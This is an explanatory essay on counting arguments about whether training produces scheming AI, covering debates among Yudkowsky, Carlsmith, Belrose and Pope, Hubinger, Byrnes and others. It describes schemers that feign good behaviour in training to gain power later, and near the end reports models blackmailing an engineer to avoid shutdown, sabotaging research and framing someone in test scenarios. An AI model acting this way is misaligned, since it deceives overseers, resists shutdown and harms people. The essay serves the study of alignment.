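Yudkowsky used an early version of the argument in *Magical Categories* (2008) to criticise a proposal by Bill Hibbard. Hibbard wanted to train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values.

A black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. The number of ways to sort them into smiles and everything else is 2 raised to that number. Suppose a machine learns from photographs of smiles, labelled yes, and of frowns, cats and boats, labelled no. Later it becomes far more intelligent than people and comes across tiny smiley faces made of molecules. Some of the concepts that fit its training data count these as smiles and others don't, so the photographs alone don't determine which concept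 the machine has learned. Yudkowsky's version of this argument takes inductive bias into account, since he describes supervised learning as almost entirely a matter of inductive bias.

It also claims that the target function is complicated, because which smiles people would want a machine to produce depends on many of their values, including some that no training photograph involves. For example, photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether it is murder to switch off the life support of a patient with severe brain damage, because nobody then had to decide such a case. If Yudkowsky is right, a bias toward simple functions could lead a learner away from the target function.

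Duncan Sabien's *Deadly by Default*, an introduction to the dangers of AI for general readers, illustrates the count with a picture. A few teal lines represent the tests an AI has to pass, and a black shape that fits them represents the AI the developers want. Several very different shapes fit the same lines. Closing the gaps between the lines would not solve the problem, because the shape could still grow into the third dimension. Sabien writes that the tests are the only constraint on the shape, and that any particular goal is a very small target in a very large space.

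### What the picture leaves out

The writer Zack Davis objected in an online discussion that the picture treats all the shapes that fit as equally likely results, regardless of their complexity. There is good evidence that the parameter-function map favours simple functions, so Davis expects training to find roughly the simplest function that fits the data.

The disagreement is easier to see in a formula. If P(f) is the weight that training gives to function f, the chance of an unintended result is

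(total P(f) of the unintended functions that fit) / (total P(f) of all the functions that fit)

Suppose one intended function and a million unintended ones fit the training data. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, the chance of getting the intended function is about one in a million. Suppose instead that each function's probability is proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of its description in bits, and that every unintended function takes 30 bits more to describe than the intended one. The unintended functions together are then less than a thousandth as likely as the intended one, so the chance of getting the intended one is about 99.9%. But if even one unintended function has a description ten bits shorter than the intended function's, it is 1,024 times as likely as the intended function, and the number of other functions hardly matters.

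Davis agreed that superintelligent AI could well kill everyone, but objected that anyone who expects training to go wrong has to explain why the simplest function that fits would be a bad one. In terms of the picture, Davis thinks the real difficulty is that developers don't know which lines to draw, not that they would get an arbitrary shape after drawing them.

Sabien replied that the bias toward simple functions is real and gives some hope, but is too weak to remove the problem. Sabien thinks developers have to show that they have constrained everything that matters, and that they have barely begun to do so. A colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, added that many different simple functions might approximate the same data. Nobody knows which of them is simplest, or why that one should be safe for people. A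 shape that looks strange to us may follow a regularity in the data that we haven't noticed.

Davis accepted that this can happen and gave the example of image classifiers that give wrong answers after tiny changes to a picture. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that this is often because classifiers use features that predict the label but that people find counterintuitive. Davis regards these errors as a separate problem from the count because they have a specific cause in the data that researchers can study.

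Both sides have a point. The formula shows that the count alone doesn't determine a probability, so the picture poorly explains why training should go wrong. But shortcut learning, such as classifying birds by their backgrounds, is an ordinary example of what the colleague is worried about.

### Counting goals

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* applies the count to the more specific fear that training will produce a *schemer*, an AI that behaves well in training because it has worked out that doing so will help it gain power later. Suppose that training rewards an AI for collecting gold coins. Only a narrow range of goals would make an AI want the coins for their own sake, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because collecting coins now would help it pursue that goal later. In what Carlsmith calls the *strict counting argument*, training will probably produce a schemer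 because more possible goals lead to scheming.

The strict argument assumes that SGD is about equally likely to select any of the models that get high reward, and Carlsmith doubts this. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but people can build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. Similarly, if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each step of gradient descent could halve the number of remaining goals, 100 steps would be enough to offset that ratio. Training a large model may take more than a million steps.

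What to count is also unclear. Suppose a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we don't know which food Bob prefers. He may choose the cuisine before the restaurant, so the odds that he went to a Chinese restaurant aren't necessarily ten to one. Likewise, training may favour one class of models over another, regardless of how many models are in each.

Carlsmith does find a *hazy* counting argument persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so without a strong reason why training would avoid this, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith admits this version is informal and unprincipled.

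### The same argument for memorisation

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions because an argument of the same form leads to a false conclusion. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to generalise, but one that only memorises its training data can do anything on other inputs. There are therefore far more ways to memorise than to generalise, so by this argument one should expect training to produce a network that memorises.

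One network learned to add two four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions fit the training data. The share of them that get even half of the other sums right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. Counting the functions that fit therefore suggests that the network should fail on new sums, but it generalised to them. The same reasoning implies that wider networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions, but they usually generalise better.

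Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for failing on held-out data. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Many had weights close to those of the network found by ordinary SGD, which was right on 98.5% of new examples.

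Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that one should give every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. The rule works for dice because people make them so that each side is equally likely to land up. In other cases, the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives any event a probability of one half. Belrose and Pope reject the principle and put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

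The addition example shows decisively that functions should not be counted equally. It gives much weaker support for a figure as low as 0.1%, because rejecting a bad reason to expect schemers does not provide a reason to expect none. The hazy argument, in particular, is compatible with training favouring other models, but it requires evidence that training does so. Such evidence now exists in the case of memorisation.

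### Counting weight settings

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks that Belrose and Pope misidentified the fault. Hubinger argues that counting is legitimate if one counts weight settings or programs instead of functions. For example, only one straight line passes through a row of points, but a huge number of programs compute that line because unused memory can hold anything, as in Bushnaq's count.

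Suppose a program has 1,000 bits of memory, and a rule for the line takes 50. The other 950 bits can have any values, so 2⁹⁵⁰ settings compute the line. A program that memorises the points might need 500 bits to store them. If specifying its outputs elsewhere takes another 200 bits, there are 2²⁰⁰ such functions, each with 300 bits free, which gives 2²⁰⁰ × 2³⁰⁰ = 2⁵⁰⁰ settings. The total would be the same with 100 or 400 bits in place of 200, so the number of possible behaviours on unseen points doesn't affect it. The line has 2⁴⁵⁰ times as many settings because it fits the data with fewer bits.

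If the argument counts weight settings rather than functions, it no longer predicts that networks memorise. But a critic in the same discussion questioned whether Hubinger's own arguments for scheming were ever about weight settings. Hubinger had contrasted many possible schemers with "only one saint" in a talk, although a single function can have a vast number of weight settings. Hubinger replied that this was a simplification for a talk. The critic also said that nobody knows enough about weight settings to count them, and Hubinger answered only that one should use the most realistic prior one can reason about. The direct measurements of the parameter-function map come from networks with a handful of inputs, and nobody has made similar measurements for the goals of a large language model.

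In a comment under Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, worked out what the corrected count implies for goals. He compared a program that contains the text "The goal is helpfulness" with one that contains only "The goal is" and takes whatever bits come next in memory as its goal. If "helpfulness" takes 20 bits, the second program has 2²⁰ (about a million) times as many settings, and almost all of them give it a goal other than helpfulness.

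The same arithmetic favoured the straight line. But a program that memorises has to store every training example, while a capable planner with an arbitrary goal can work out that giving the right answers serves its goal, so it fits the training data without using any bits to store the examples. On this reasoning, the success of networks at ordinary tasks is not evidence against scheming, because the same count predicts both that networks generalise and that they have arbitrary goals.

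This reasoning fails if a schemer needs more than 20 extra bits to specify when to pretend and when to stop, because the program with the fixed goal then has more settings. Belrose and Pope expect the inductive bias of real networks to disfavour scheming, because scheming requires long chains of reasoning and a sudden change of behaviour in response to subtle cues, whereas networks favour functions whose outputs change gradually. Byrnes replies that anyone discussing very powerful AI has already assumed that it can plan and deceive, so the bits for those abilities are already there. But a network that can deceive may still lack the disposition to do so throughout training, and nobody has estimated how many more bits that disposition would take.

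Byrnes concedes that deception takes more computing time than honesty, since a deceptive system has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling. A prior that penalises slow programs would therefore count against schemers, though perhaps only very slightly. He also agrees that the argument barely applies to systems that cannot scheme, such as simple game-playing agents, and he is unsure whether it is a good way to think about the best current language models.

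Describing an AI as a program with a blank after "The goal is" also assumes that the AI keeps its goal in one place, separate from the machinery that pursues it. Belrose and Pope think this is unlikely, because planning machinery that works for any goal takes a lot of resources to maintain, and networks usually do better when training shapes the whole network for its task. In their view, a network learns many habits suited to particular situations, and a "goal" is people's summary of the resulting behaviour. If they are right, there is no blank to fill with random bits, and the question becomes which patterns of behaviour carry over to new situations. They acknowledge that this is still an open question.

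Davis praised the core of Belrose and Pope's essay in a review, but later lowered his rating from +9 to +1 because of Byrnes's comment. He said his remarks about simple goals had assumed a prior that penalises slow programs, and that he needed to think more about systems that can already deceive.

### Simpler by definition and simpler in training

Some arguments for expecting scheming appeal directly to simplicity rather than counting. Because a schemer can have almost any goal, training can give it a very simple one, whereas the intended goal may be complicated. Carlsmith warns that people easily confuse two meanings of "simpler" here.

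Suppose a thousand people in a town are equally likely to have committed a murder, and half of them are men. Establishing that a man did it takes only one bit of evidence, because it halves the number of suspects. Establishing that a man with brown hair and a dog did it takes more. The first hypothesis is simpler only in the sense that it covers more suspects. Carlsmith calls this *trivial simplicity*, because it makes simpler hypotheses more probable by definition. Occam's razor, by contrast, could be false, because it holds that hypotheses that are simpler by a measure independent of probability are more likely to be true.

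If most of the models that do well in training are schemers, then "training produces a schemer" is a simple hypothesis in the trivial sense. It does not follow that any schemer runs a simpler algorithm than an honest model does, and only that kind of simplicity could affect which model SGD produces. Belrose and Pope similarly object that, since any prior can be rewritten as a preference for short descriptions, we can't discover which hypothesis is likely by asking which one feels simple.

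Carlsmith considers two nontrivial measures of simplicity. One is the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten as a program in a language such as Python, which again depends on the choice of language. The other is the number of parameters the network uses to run the algorithm. Carlsmith finds it plausible that training favours simplicity in the second sense, because a model that uses fewer parameters for one thing has more left for other things that increase reward. The experiments on random networks, including Mingard's, suggest that SGD may also favour simple functions regardless of reward.

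Carlsmith calculates that a schemer would save at most about one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters. If 1% of the model stores at least 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters at most, so leaving one out would free no more than a millionth of the model. But a schemer can't leave it out, because it has to understand what its trainers want in order to pretend. It saves only on the *pointer*, the part of the model that marks one concept it already has as its goal. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, an efficient pointer takes about 50 bits on average, so at one parameter per bit the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters.

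A 50-bit difference in description length is negligible if simplicity matters only because spare parameters can be used to increase reward. But if SGD weights functions by 2⁻ᴸ, where L is description length in bits, the same difference changes the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Some small networks with random weights roughly follow this weighting. Nobody has established which account fits large models, so it is too early to treat simplicity as strong evidence either way.

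If training favoured simple goals very strongly, and the simplest possible long-term goal happened to be "maximise hydrogen", training should produce models with that goal even if all of the training was about gold coins. Carlsmith doubts that this would happen. If training made familiar concepts easier to turn into goals, schemers would end up with goals related to gold. But the intended goal would also be easier for training to reach, since it is among the concepts that training involves most.

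Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. A network that overfits could output the same number for every sum outside its training data, which is simpler than adding, so by the same reasoning training should prefer it. This parody is weaker than their first because the network would still have to get the 992 training sums right. A table of those answers alone would take about 14,000 bits, at about 14 bits each, whereas a short program can add any two numbers. A schemer that works out its answers would not need such a table.

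### How regular training is

If tiny accidents during training decided which function a network learned, designers could not predict its behaviour even if they understood their data perfectly. Davis contrasts this "chaotic" possibility with a "regular" one, in which the result depends on the architecture and the data in ways that people can study in advance. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, suggests that an AI's preferences might be chaotic enough to differ from one training run to the next.

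Davis thinks the evidence favours regularity. Draxler and colleagues showed in 2018 that a continuous path of low loss connects the weights of one trained network to those of another. Moschella and colleagues found in 2022 that networks trained on different data had representations so alike that one network could use another's without further training. Belrose and Pope add that John Miller and colleagues compared many architectures and tasks and found that performance on the training data predicted performance on test data very well, even when the test data looked fairly different.

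These results suggest that networks with the same training reach related solutions. They are less informative about behaviour in unusual situations. For example, a path of low training loss can connect two networks that disagree about inputs outside the training data.

Langosco and colleagues tested such a disagreement in a video game. They trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. But when they put the coin in a random place in about 2% of the training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin.

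Davis emphasises the second half of the result. An astronomical number of rules fit the training levels, including the few with a moved coin, but disagree with "get the coin" elsewhere. The agent learned none of them, presumably because they are more complicated. The first half supports the opposing view, since the agent reliably learned the wrong rule. Regular training makes mistakes easier to study and correct, but someone still has to think of a change that exposes them, such as moving the coin.

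Another commenter denied that training gives people what they want. They argued that, on any reasonable guess about which functions a network favours, the likely functions that fit the data but generalise badly still far outweigh those that generalise as people want. Davis replied that, if this were true, image classifiers wouldn't work, and neither would assistants that follow instructions in many languages after instruction training mostly in English. That is a fair reply to a general claim about deep learning, but it doesn't settle what happens when an AI's situation changes as much as the more worrying scenarios suppose.

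### When alignment training carries over

*Alignment training* aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. It can't cover every situation, so developers rely on the model's inductive bias to generalise from the examples it does cover. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that this bias depends on earlier training. After pretraining, they trained models on documents that discuss a "model spec", a description of how the model should behave. Two models trained on documents about different specs could end up with different values after identical alignment training. The alignment examples were consistent with both sets of values, so which set a model learned depended on the earlier documents.

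*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a failure that Anthropic had found in its own models. In one fictional scenario, a model reading a company's emails learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, blackmailed the engineer. Similar scenarios gave models a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

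Almost all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of ordinary chats, without the software tools the model could use in these tests. Kutasov and colleagues think the model therefore fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. Their explanation fits a result from one of the sabotage tests, in which the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

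They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training on different sets of examples and averaged its rate of misbehaviour over the three kinds of test. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining to misbehave in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the model's ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
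| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the second row, every example showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test, but the model still misbehaved in 15% of cases. In the last row, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the examples are much less like the test. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much text about scenarios similar to the test. The quality of the answers was crucial, since the model misbehaved in 19% of cases without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to agree with its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have.

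A broader automated assessment, which covered many other kinds of misbehaviour, showed clearer differences between the methods. The model trained to give advice had the best overall score. Training on scenarios like the tests improved the test results but did not improve scores on the broader assessment by a comparable amount. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. However, it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

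Both sides of the counting debate can cite these results. Thousands of correct examples did not teach the models the general rule that the researchers wanted, so good behaviour on the training examples is weak evidence that a model has learned the intended rule. But a small set of conversations about other people's dilemmas improved behaviour in a test that the conversations never mentioned, which we would not expect if training picked arbitrarily among all the functions that fit the data. The researchers could influence how the models generalised by choosing different data.

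In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues changed the model's starting point by training it on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories did not target blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good responses. We would expect this if pretraining acts partly as a prior, though the researchers are not sure which features of the stories matter.

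The results don't show how likely scheming is. Both models in the experiments finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so they could not have read about it, but a model that suspected a test for other reasons could also behave well to pass. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful action on its own. They also found that, after training on the constitution, a model gave different answers when they asked what Claude thinks and when they asked what the model itself thinks, and that this difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.
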